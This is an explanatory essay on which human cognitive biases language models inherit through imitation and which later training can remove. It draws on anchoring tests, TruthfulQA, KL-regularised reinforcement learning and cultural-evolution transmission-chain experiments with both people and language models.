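# Which Human Biases Language Models Inherit, and Which They Lose Through Training Beyond Imitation

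## What does it mean for a language model to inherit a human bias?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to follow the text so far. Developers build large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in stages. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a huge collection of human writing well. Later stages change the model's output using other signals, such as human ratings or automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

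Many mistakes in human writing are slips particular to one writer. Others recur in the same form across large numbers of people, and psychologists have studied these as cognitive biases since the 1970s. Researchers have since found many of the same patterns in language models. Models seem to have copied some of these errors from human writing, but a model can also develop a human-looking error without copying it. The cause matters because training that removes a copied error may do nothing about an error that arose another way.

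### Anchoring, and how to score it

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory or indifference to irrelevant wording. "Systematic" means the errors tend to go in the same direction, so they do not cancel over many people or many questions. Without a norm, we could say that two answers differ but not that either is wrong.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of one such bias, anchoring, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not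 reduce the effect. The participants violated the norm that information irrelevant to a question should not change the answer, and we can see this without knowing the true percentage.

Anchoring also persists when experimenters tell people to disregard the anchor, according to *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes an experiment in which people gave higher estimates when the anchor was "7,300 m" than when it was "7.3 km", which is the same distance.

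Tests for language models replace the wheel with a written vignette. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) presents such tests for 30 biases. In one, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. The control prompt asks the model to choose one of eleven allocation levels, from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

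The bias score is the shift in a model's answers between the neutral prompt and the prompt with the irrelevant cue, signed so that positive means the human direction. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, computes it as

s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

where C is the average position on the scale that the model chooses under the control prompt, T is the average under the treatment prompt, and n is the number of options. Dividing by n − 1, the longest possible move, keeps s between −1 and +1. The factor k is either +1 or −1 and flips the sign where necessary, so that a positive score always means a move in the direction that the bias predicts for people. If a model picks 50% on average without the anchor and 70% with it, it has moved two steps out of a possible ten and scores 0.2.

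Some scores are negative. Kraishan measured six biases in seven models, and only anchoring ran in the human direction. Studies may also calculate scores differently. Malberg and colleagues usually divide by the larger of the two answers instead of by the length of the scale, so their average anchoring score of 0.39, over 20 models from 2024, is not directly comparable with the 0.2 above.

Whether a model should ignore the cue is debatable. The participants in 1974 watched a wheel produce the number, so they could see it was arbitrary. A model that receives the question about 87% has no such evidence, and in a real office a manager might learn something from a question like that about what colleagues consider normal. The score measures sensitivity to the cue. Calling that sensitivity an error assumes that the cue deserved no weight, which is a safer assumption for some vignettes than for others.

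### Why a perfect imitator repeats the error rate

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which is calculated without checking whether the text is true.

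Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 70% of the people who write about it give the wrong one. If the model puts probability q on the wrong answer, its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.7. With natural logarithms the penalty at that point is about 0.61. A model that gave the wrong answer only 10% of the time would incur about 1.64. So a perfect imitator gets the question wrong 70% of the time, and further training on the same text would push a better-informed model back towards that rate.

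The same holds for any number of answers. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) gives the standard decomposition of the expected penalty into two terms. The first is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the writers are and which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model matches the writers' probabilities. Real models have finite size and data, so they approach this optimum without reaching it.

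The 70% holds for text in a given context, though, not for the model as a whole. A model predicts the next words from all the preceding text, so it may reproduce the error rate of web forums after an opening that looks like a forum post, and the much lower rate of textbooks after one that looks like a textbook. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) changed the prompt to get the same models to write passages that either debunked or defended popular myths.

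In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high likelihood under the distribution of the training text. They contrasted imitative falsehoods with errors that come from learning the text badly. For example, when they asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, for 1241 × 123, it answered 14,812. The product is 152,643, and no popular misconception about multiplication explains the mistake. A larger model that predicts its training text better should make fewer errors of that sort but more imitative falsehoods, because it copies misconceptions more faithfully.

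The results fitted this prediction for the models available at the time. On 817 questions about topics such as health, law and conspiracies, all of which some people would answer wrongly, the best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. For example, when the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but uninformative answer, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

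The 58% is a poor guide to how often models of that period were wrong in general, because the researchers discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. That filter might also have favoured questions that a large model gets wrong for some other reason, such as odd phrasing. The trend with size is better evidence. Larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, so phrasing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

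### How an imitator can outperform the people it imitates

If imitation reproduces the error rate of its sources, a model should never be better than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Transcendence*. In their setting, several experts label the same kinds of input, and the learner ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

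A model need not produce answers at the frequencies it learned. Operators can make it favour likely answers more strongly by lowering the sampling temperature, τ. The standard method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the model reproduces the learned frequencies. Near τ = 0, it gives its most likely answer almost every time, which amounts to a plurality vote among the people it imitates.

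Voting helps when mistakes are independent. If each writer has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and the mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer has a 10% chance. A model that always outputs the most likely answer is then right every time, even though each writer is wrong 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players below a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if choosing the most common move filters out occasional blunders. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. The researchers suggest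 this is because stronger players' moves vary less. They did find less variety in the common positions they could check, but the explanation is a hypothesis about one failed case.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner demonstration, using a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each knew only part of it. The experts' mistakes were random and independent of one another. A model trained on 100 experts, who each had 20% of the facts right, answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

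When 70% of writers get a question wrong, the vote favors the wrong answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the model's error rate from 70% to about 84%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the error rate approaches 100%. Cognitive biases push most people the same way, so averaging does not remove them. It makes the model more consistent in repeating what most of its sources believed, whether true or false. Abreu and colleagues accept this point for ordinary text, where non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

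They describe two other ways in which an imitator can outperform its sources. In what they call skill generalization, a model combines facts that no single expert knew together. Skill selection, which bears more directly on shared errors, works when people write more about what they understand than about what they don't. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 hold a misconception, and that the 30 who know better each write about it four times as often as the others. The text then contains 120 correct statements for every 70 false ones, so a majority vote over the statements gives the right answer even though a majority vote among the people would not. A model copies the error rate in its training text, which can be far from the rate in the population.

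Something like this may explain the results of Koopman and Zuccon, who asked four models about 50 myths of popular psychology, including the claims that people use only 10% of their brains and that the polygraph reliably detects lies. With neutral wording, the models rated between 8% and 24% of the myths as true, compared with human figures of 51% and 63%. A model that simply copied public opinion would have endorsed many more. But Koopman and Zuccon could not tell whether debunking outweighed the myths in the training text, since most developers do not publish that text. The models had also gone through later training, which could have lowered the figure by itself. Adding "I truly believe" in front of a myth generally made the models endorse more of them.

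### Training that goes beyond imitation

Instruction tuning is a later stage of training that still relies on imitation. Developers continue the same next-token training on examples of requests and good replies. The best possible result is a model that exactly imitates whoever wrote the replies, which in some projects is another model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce replies that people rate highly. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*).

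In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is correct rather than whether people like it. A verifier might compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. Developers use RLVR heavily to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

In self-play, a model supplies its own opponents or problems. A chess program, for example, can play against copies of itself and use the result of each game to learn which moves to favour.

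In debate, models argue for competing answers, either before a judge or until they agree. Debate can be used to train models, by rewarding the side that persuades the judge, or just to get an answer from them without further training.

A single formula covers much of this. Developers usually do not let the model chase reward without limit. Korbak and colleagues explain why: the optimum of pure reward maximisation is a model that outputs only its highest-scoring text, again and again. The common remedy is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the one from which training started. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the reward minus β log(p_new / p_old) must come to the same value for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

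p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. p_old is the probability the starting model gives that answer, and p_new is its probability after ideal training. r is the reward for the answer, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide by the sum over all answers to make the probabilities add up to one.

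If one answer gets one unit more reward than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.25. If two answers get the same reward, their odds stay the same as in the starting model, so a reward that scores the true and false answers equally leaves the 70/30 split in place. An answer that started with probability zero stays at zero.

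Fan points out that RLHF and RLVR have the same objective and differ only in the source of r. Raters who share the misconception would push the 70% up, while a verifier with the correct answer would push it down. Fan adds that the algorithms used in practice only approximate this optimum, so training moves toward the formula's result but may not reach it.

### Four possible origins of a human-like error

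The most familiar reason a model makes a human error is that the human text it learned from contains the error, as when it repeats the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

Human ratings are another source of bias. A reward model learns whatever its raters prefer, including preferences that have nothing to do with accuracy. Korbak and colleagues list several places where bias can enter, from the guidelines that developers write for raters to the choice of whom to hire. Raters also often disagree. In two well-known projects, they agreed in 68% and 72% of cases. Random disagreement should partly average out when a reward model is trained on many thousands of judgments, but a bias that most raters share will remain.

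The prediction objective can produce a human-like error without any human having made it. Fan, building on earlier work by Wakayama and Suzuki, describes the ideal predictor as a Bayesian one that uses everything in the prompt that was informative in training. Numbers in a document tend to resemble the numbers just before them. A model could learn this from thermometer readings, which involve no human judgment, and might then lean towards 87 in the budget vignette. The same tendency would help it predict most text but would count as a bias in an anchoring test. This explanation of anchoring is a conjecture, but it shows that a positive bias score does not by itself prove inheritance.

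The remaining possibility is that people and models make the same error because both have limited computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources, and argue that this can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. *Pause before action* outlines how the approach explains anchoring. In this account, a person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers small changes to their estimate. They are more likely to accept a change when the new value is more probable or the current one is less probable. With enough steps, the starting point would stop mattering, but each step takes time, so it can be sensible to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

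A language model also does a limited amount of computation per token, so similar shortcuts might help it. Researchers dispute whether anchoring works this way even in people, and *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites experiments that found no sign of such adjustment in the standard task. Shortcuts could still help a model even if they don't explain anchoring in people.

A model inherits an error from people only if it learns the error from their writing or ratings. An error caused by the prediction objective or limited computation could appear even in a model trained without any biased text, and removing bias from the text or ratings would not fix it.

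These origins are hard to tell apart because most experiments compare stages of training. For example, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares the effects of pretraining, instruction data and randomness in training. Pretraining combines human text with the prediction objective, and it also fixes much of what the model can compute in a single step. A bias that dates from pretraining could therefore come from the text, the objective or the limits on that computation, and only human ratings would be an unlikely source.

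## Why do biased beliefs survive being passed from person to person?

Much of the text that language models learn from repeats what its writers heard or read elsewhere. Most people who write the false claim that humans use only 10% of their brains, for example, picked it up this way. Some such errors circulate for generations, although we might expect them to disappear as random slips in retelling change them in different ways and people who notice they are false stop repeating them.

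Researchers in cultural evolution study how beliefs and practices change as people learn them from one another. They have two main explanations of why errors last. One is based on whom and what people choose to copy, and the other on how people distort what they copy.

### What retelling does to a story

In a transmission chain, each participant learns from the previous one's output, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method and published his results in 1932. His participants read a text, such as a Native American folk tale, and later tried to recall it. The next person read that recalled version, and so on. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews Bartlett's experiments and later ones.

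The stories became much shorter and more familiar, and lost most of their detail. The English participants could make little sense of the supernatural events in the folk tales, so they dropped those events or replaced them with ordinary ones. Bartlett concluded that people seldom reproduce what they read, and instead remember the gist and rebuild the rest from what they already know. Folk tales survived better than his other material. He thought this was because people already know how a folk tale goes.

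Bartlett's stories changed in a consistent direction, towards what his participants already expected. If participants had forgotten details at random, separate chains that began with the same story would have ended with unrelated fragments. Mesoudi and Whiten cite later experiments in which stories similarly drifted towards gender stereotypes.

Some kinds of information also survive retelling better than others. In *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) compared gossip, which they defined as information about intense relationships between other people, with information about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. They ran two experiments with ten chains of four people each. They scored recall by splitting the texts into single statements and counting how many of the originals each person reproduced (*Data and reanalysis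 in R for Mesoudi, Whiten & Dunbar (2006)*). In the first experiment, people passed on more of the gossip, and did so more accurately, than the other two kinds of material. The second experiment controlled for how coherent the texts were as stories. Gossip kept its advantage, but information about everyday social interactions survived just as well.

The recall advantage of gossip is better established than that of social content in general. A later reanalysis of the same data, *mesoudi2006_reanalysis.R*, found that people recalled gossip more accurately than everyday social content in the second experiment too. A master's thesis from the University of Edinburgh, *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), repeated part of the study. People again recalled gossip best, but their recall of social and non-social stories did not clearly differ. In all of these chains, a statement survived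 if people remembered it, and nobody could check whether it was true.

### Selection and attraction

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson explain cultural change mainly by selection. Beliefs vary, and a belief spreads when people copy it more readily than other beliefs. Boyd and Richerson describe several kinds of biased transmission, which are tendencies to copy one belief over another.

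Suppose people in a village disagree about whether a harmless berry is poisonous. A story about someone who died after eating it is easier to remember than one about someone who ate it and felt fine, so the first story spreads further because of a content bias. A child who adopts whatever most of the neighbours believe shows a conformist bias, and one who follows the respected village healer shows a prestige bias. A child could also watch who eats the berry and how they feel the next day, which would be payoff-based selection, a process that favours whatever people have seen to work.

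Mesoudi and Whiten summarise Boyd and Richerson's prestige bias as copying people who are prestigious or successful. The difference between prestige and success affects whether errors survive, because a healer can be widely respected and still be wrong about berries. Of the tendencies in the village, only payoff-based selection depends on what the berry does to people.

Conformist copying can make a common error more common. Suppose that 70% of adults think a harmless berry is poisonous, and that each child asks three adults at random and adopts the majority view. Then 78% of the children will think so. If each later generation learns the same way, the figure rises to 88% and then to 96%. The same process would spread a true belief just as fast if 70% of the adults started with it.

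The anthropologist Dan Sperber starts from Bartlett's observation that people rebuild what they hear. If everyone's mind rebuilds a story in a similar way, the retellings will converge on the same form even though nobody copies accurately. Sperber calls such a form a cultural attractor. Ghosts may be one example. A ghost is easy to understand because it has wishes and plans like a person, and striking because it passes through walls. Mesoudi and Whiten cite an experiment in which descriptions that broke a few intuitive expectations, as a ghost does, survived transmission better than ordinary or merely bizarre ones.

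The two schools disagree about what keeps culture stable. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes attraction theory as concerned with biased transformation, and the school of Boyd and Richerson as concerned with selection. Attraction theorists can point out that the copying in Bartlett's chains was far too inaccurate to preserve anything by itself. They can also explain why societies with no contact arrive at similar ideas. For example, hunter-gatherers around the world organize their knowledge of plants and animals in similar ways. *Biological adaptations for culture* (Scott-Phillips, 2022) argues that culture can emerge and persist even if people have no special mental adaptations for transmitting it.

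Attraction is worse at explaining the survival of things that nobody would rebuild from a rough memory. A good bow depends on many features that have to fit together, and a learner who fills the gaps with intuition will probably make a bad one. Selection theorists can say that such techniques last because people seek out those who do them well. Mesoudi and Whiten, who are selection theorists themselves, add that their school never assumed perfect copying and that a content bias closely resembles an attractor. Jansson suggests that some attractors may consist of beliefs people acquired earlier, which would make those attractors products of culture.

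Selection and attraction probably both operate, in proportions that depend on the material. If selection keeps an error alive, changing whom people copy should help. If attraction does, correcting everyone once may achieve little, because the next learners will rebuild the error from the corrected version.

### What happens when learners learn only from each other

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes what learners in a chain end up believing if they reason well but learn only from one another. In this model, called iterated learning, each learner infers a hypothesis from the previous learner's data and then produces data for the next. The paper is about languages, but the mathematics applies to any belief.

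Each learner begins with a prior, P(h), which is the probability of each hypothesis h before any evidence. Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as innate tendencies, limited memory or experience with other subjects. All learners share the same prior. After seeing data d, a learner updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

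P(d | h) is the probability that someone who holds h would produce d. P(d) is the average of this probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior. In the simplest version, the learner samples from the posterior, so the learner has a 30% chance of adopting a hypothesis whose posterior is 0.3. Experiments have often found that people match their choices to probabilities in this way.

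Suppose that everyone in the village starts with a prior of 0.8 that the berry is poisonous and 0.2 that it is harmless. Each teacher tells one anecdote, which fits the teacher's belief 90% of the time and misleads the learner 10% of the time. After an anecdote about illness, the posterior for "poisonous" is

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973

After an anecdote about a pleasant meal, it is

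0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.308

If the teacher believes the berry is poisonous, the learner will come to believe it with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, or 0.91. If the teacher believes it is harmless, the probability is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or 0.37. Now let x be the chance that a teacher believes in the poison. The chain stops changing when the learner's chance equals the teacher's, which means

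x = 0.91x + 0.37(1 − x)

The solution is x = 0.8, the same as the prior.

This holds for any number of hypotheses and any kind of data. Suppose that teachers already hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. Then the data they produce will have the probabilities P(d), and the chance that the next learner adopts h is

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all the data someone could produce add up to one. So once a chain reaches the prior, it stays there. By a standard theorem about random processes of this kind, the chain will also reach the prior from any starting point, as long as learners can sometimes move from any hypothesis to any other. The exception is a chain in which the data are never misleading or ambiguous. Everyone then keeps the first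 teacher's belief.

A village whose first teacher knew that the berry was harmless would quickly lose this knowledge. The chance that a learner believes the berry is poisonous is 0.37 after one step, 0.57 after two and 0.77 after five. More reliable teaching slows the loss, but the chance eventually rises to 0.8 either way. If only 1% of anecdotes were misleading, the chance after five steps would be 0.21.

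The calculation never uses the fact that the berry is harmless. If 10% of observations mislead, for example because somebody falls ill from something else, a villager who sees five people eat the berry would wrongly conclude that it is poisonous only about 3% of the time. The first five learners in the chain also receive five pieces of evidence between them, but the fifth learner is wrong 77% of the time, because each learner applies the prior again to what is left of the original evidence.

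The result changes for learners who always adopt the most probable hypothesis, which is roughly what a language model does when its sampling temperature is near zero. With the numbers above, such a learner believes whatever the latest anecdote suggests, because a pleasant meal lowers the probability of poison to 0.308. The belief has a 10% chance of flipping at each step, in either direction, so the probability that a learner holds it settles at 0.5 and the shared bias has no effect.

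This depends on every anecdote being informative. If half of them fit both beliefs equally well, learners who hear one of those fall back on the prior and always choose "poisonous". The chain then settles at about 0.92 whatever the exact prior, even if it is only 0.55, so a slight shared leaning can become a nearly universal belief. If more than 20% of the informative anecdotes are misleading, a single one cannot outweigh a prior of 0.8, and every learner chooses "poisonous" from the first step.

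Real people have different priors and more than one teacher. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) notes the criticism that one-to-one chains are unrealistic, and cites an experiment in which learning once from each of two people worked better than learning twice from one. With several teachers, the end point can depend on more than the prior. Learners that do not follow Bayes' rule can still show similar dynamics to those that do, according to work cited by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*.

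### A test with human learners

In 2007, psychologists tested the prediction on 288 undergraduates in Louisiana, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar and used a slider to guess the height of the vertical bar that went with it. After each of 50 training guesses, the screen showed the correct height. The students then made another 50 guesses without feedback.

The experimenters used a rule to set the correct heights for the first student in each chain. In some chains wider bars went with taller ones, and in others with shorter ones. Other chains began with a U-shaped relationship or with random pairs. For every later student, the "correct" heights were the previous student's test answers. Nobody told the students that their answers would train someone else.

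Earlier experiments had shown that people most easily learn the rule "wider means taller", so the experimenters expected the chains to drift toward it. In 28 of the 32 chains, including chains that had started with random pairs, the students converged on that rule within a few generations. Three chains settled on the opposite rule, and one did not settle. This is roughly what we would expect if people's prior strongly favours the first rule but gives some probability to the opposite rule. Nine generations are too few to measure the prior precisely.

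The students received a correction after every wrong answer in training, but this did not stop the drift because the corrections came from the previous student. Such feedback makes people better at reproducing their teacher's answers, whether or not those answers are right.

### Feedback from outside the chain

A 2019 experiment used a physical device instead. University students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. There were 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first in each chain could see the previous participant's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour on the first participants' final attempt to 145.7 after five generations, close to the maximum possible of about 154.

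The students' understanding did not improve. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the last.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and hand it on. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 32 received one that dealt with a single factor, either the distance of the weights from the axle or the position of the wheel's centre of mass, and only six received one that covered both. People with a one-factor theory mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They understood that factor better than people without a theory did, but understood the other factor worse. Participants could tell which wheels to abandon because every wheel was timed on the track, but they had no such direct test of the theories.

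Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the study, warned against reading too much into the students' poor understanding. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he pointed out that they had avoided changes that would have made both acceleration and speed worse. The students' guesses were fairly sensible, and selection among random guesses might have achieved much less.

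The wheel experiment had no comparison group in which the previous participant's speeds were hidden, so it cannot show how much the visible speeds contributed. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, ran that comparison with 3,450 people. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order. They could compare two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more if they needed fewer comparisons.

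Thompson and colleagues set up 20 populations and followed each for 12 generations. In half of them, participants could see how well members of the previous generation had done before choosing whom to learn from, while in the other half they chose without this information. Both halves started from the same first generations, whose members had worked alone.

Participants discovered several sorting methods that computer scientists already know. The most common was selection sort, which makes the same 15 comparisons every time and always succeeds. Gnome sort was more efficient because it adapts each comparison to the results of earlier ones and sometimes needs only five, but people found it harder to describe and learn. Only 13% of people who worked alone used it.

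Selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations where scores were hidden, while gnome sort came to dominate eight of the ten where scores were visible. In the last four generations, average performance was 0.514 with visible scores and 0.433 without, out of a maximum of 1. People who worked alone averaged 0.33. In a follow-up experiment, people who practised alone for 52 trials did better than the populations with hidden scores but worse than those with visible scores. Long practice with feedback from the task was therefore more useful than many generations of copying without knowing whose method worked.

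These results are also relevant to the dispute between the two schools. Selection sort behaved like an attractor, because it was the easiest method to pass on and populations drifted towards it. Gnome sort remained hard to learn even where it spread, and about 65% of those who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. Gnome sort survived because enough people sought out good teachers to make up for these failures.

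However, selection sort is an inferior method, not a false belief. Neither experiment removed a misconception that everyone started with, so extending the results from better techniques to fewer biases is an inference.

Seeing outcomes can also help people improve a practice while narrowing their search for a better one. Perez and Derex (2026), in *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, asked 400 people in three-generation chains to assign eight guests to rooms over ten trials, and showed them their score after each trial. Some participants inherited a complete arrangement from the previous person, while others inherited a rule of thumb, such as which two guests should be neighbours. Total scores were 5,156 for people who inherited nothing, 6,081 for those who inherited an arrangement and 5,959 for those who inherited a rule.

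People who inherited an arrangement tried 7.8 different ones on average, compared with about 9.1 in the other groups, and nobody found the best solution. When people passed on rules, the share of correct rules grew over the generations. Written theories did not help in the wheel experiment, probably because a general theory of rolling wheels is much harder to test than a rule about two neighbours, which a participant can check within a trial or two.

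### What this predicts for shared biases

We can extend the village example to see how much outside evidence shifts a shared belief. Suppose that each learner hears one anecdote from the previous learner and also sees one person eat the berry. As before, 10% of observations are misleading, and learners give both kinds of evidence equal weight. In a chain of samplers, the chance that a learner believes the berry is poisonous then settles at 43%, compared with 80% when learners observe nobody. With two observations per learner, it settles at 15%. Every learner starts with the same prior in all three cases.

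The theory and the experiments together suggest that copying alone should preserve the biases that learners share, and may amplify them. Selection by real outcomes can remove these biases, but only where outcomes are visible. A language model in pretraining is one more learner in the chain, and further training on text from people or other models adds more copying. A verifier could supply real outcomes, as the track did by timing the wheels. Guo and colleagues report an early result in this direction. In chains of language models, filtering the text by task performance preserved a kind of linguistic structure that random filtering did not.

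Visible outcomes can correct a biased belief only if someone tries the alternative. Gnome sort could spread only because a few people had discovered it. Villagers who are sure that a berry is poisonous will not eat it, so they produce no evidence against their belief. Similarly, a reward cannot strengthen a correct answer that a model never gives.

The prediction would be wrong if models kept a bias on questions where training rewarded correct answers, even though they sometimes answered those questions correctly. It would also be wrong if models lost a bias after being trained only to imitate people who share it.

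## Do language models distort what they pass on in the way people do?

Researchers can run Bartlett's experiment on a language model by asking it to retell a text, giving the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeating. The copies remember nothing of earlier rounds and all have the same tendencies. In the mathematics of iterated learning, all learners start from the same prior, and the copies fit this assumption more closely than people do.

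### Stories that people had already retold

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT the texts from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each text, then to shorten the result twice more. They ran five of these chains per experiment with the January 2023 version and recorded which details remained.

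Each text combines competing kinds of detail. In one, a wife cooks for a dinner party for her husband's boss but goes out for drinks with friends beforehand. In another, a girl flying to Australia is upgraded to business class and sits near a man with a nasty cold. A third includes a student's affair with a professor, a missed lecture and the weather. The other texts are two invented creation myths and a list of statements about a running shoe, one of which warns of sprained ankles.

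ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of detail that people had. It retained a larger share of details that fit gender stereotypes than of those that don't, by about 6 percentage points. The gap was about 12 points for negative events over positive ones, 32 for social information over non-social, and 52 for threats over other statements about the shoe. The flight story also includes ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT mostly resolved these negatively, as people had.

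Not all of these content biases are errors. The shoe summary was meant for a friend thinking of buying the shoes, who would want to know about sprained ankles. Turning the man with the bag into a thief is more clearly a mistake.

ChatGPT did not match people exactly. In the human chains, details that broke the gender stereotype survived better in the early steps, and stereotypical details survived better only over the whole chain. ChatGPT kept more of the stereotypical details from the first summary onward. Acerbi and Stubbersfield also list ChatGPT's preference for gossip over everyday social information as a difference, because the original study with people found no such preference. But the later reanalysis of that study's data did find one, so people and ChatGPT may share it.

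Most of the loss happened in the first summary, so a single request is enough to produce the bias. Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a model's bias can only come from its training material, so the human text must be rich in the kind of content the model favors. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* goes further and takes the result as a sign that the biases seen in laboratory chains also operate in real-world culture. Both inferences are plausible, but OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those ratings from the effect of the human text.

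Counting surviving details also misses what a reteller adds. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024) compared human and ChatGPT retellings, with 1,068 people rating their emotional content. The human retellers invented more than ChatGPT, and some switched to another character's point of view, even late in a chain of retellings. Overall emotion stayed stable. The study suggests that both people and ChatGPT may selectively keep negative details while adding new material that balances them.

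### Fifty or a hundred retellings

Three steps are too few to show where a chain ends up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They started from 20 human-written texts and told the models to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the text they received. At each step they measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

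To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain many times would bring every text to the same value, I / (1 − s). They call this value the attractor's position and treat 1 − s as its strength. For example, if I = 0.4 and s = 0.2, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. A text that started at 1 would then be at 0.6 after one chain and 0.52 after two.

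Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, but the definition is loose because any slope below 1 counts. The method also assumes a single end point, so its straight line cannot represent the two clusters that positivity formed in the two Llama 3 models.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero as models passed texts on. Attractors were also stronger when the instructions gave models more freedom, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. This fits the idea that learners fall back on their own tendencies where the input constrains them least. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

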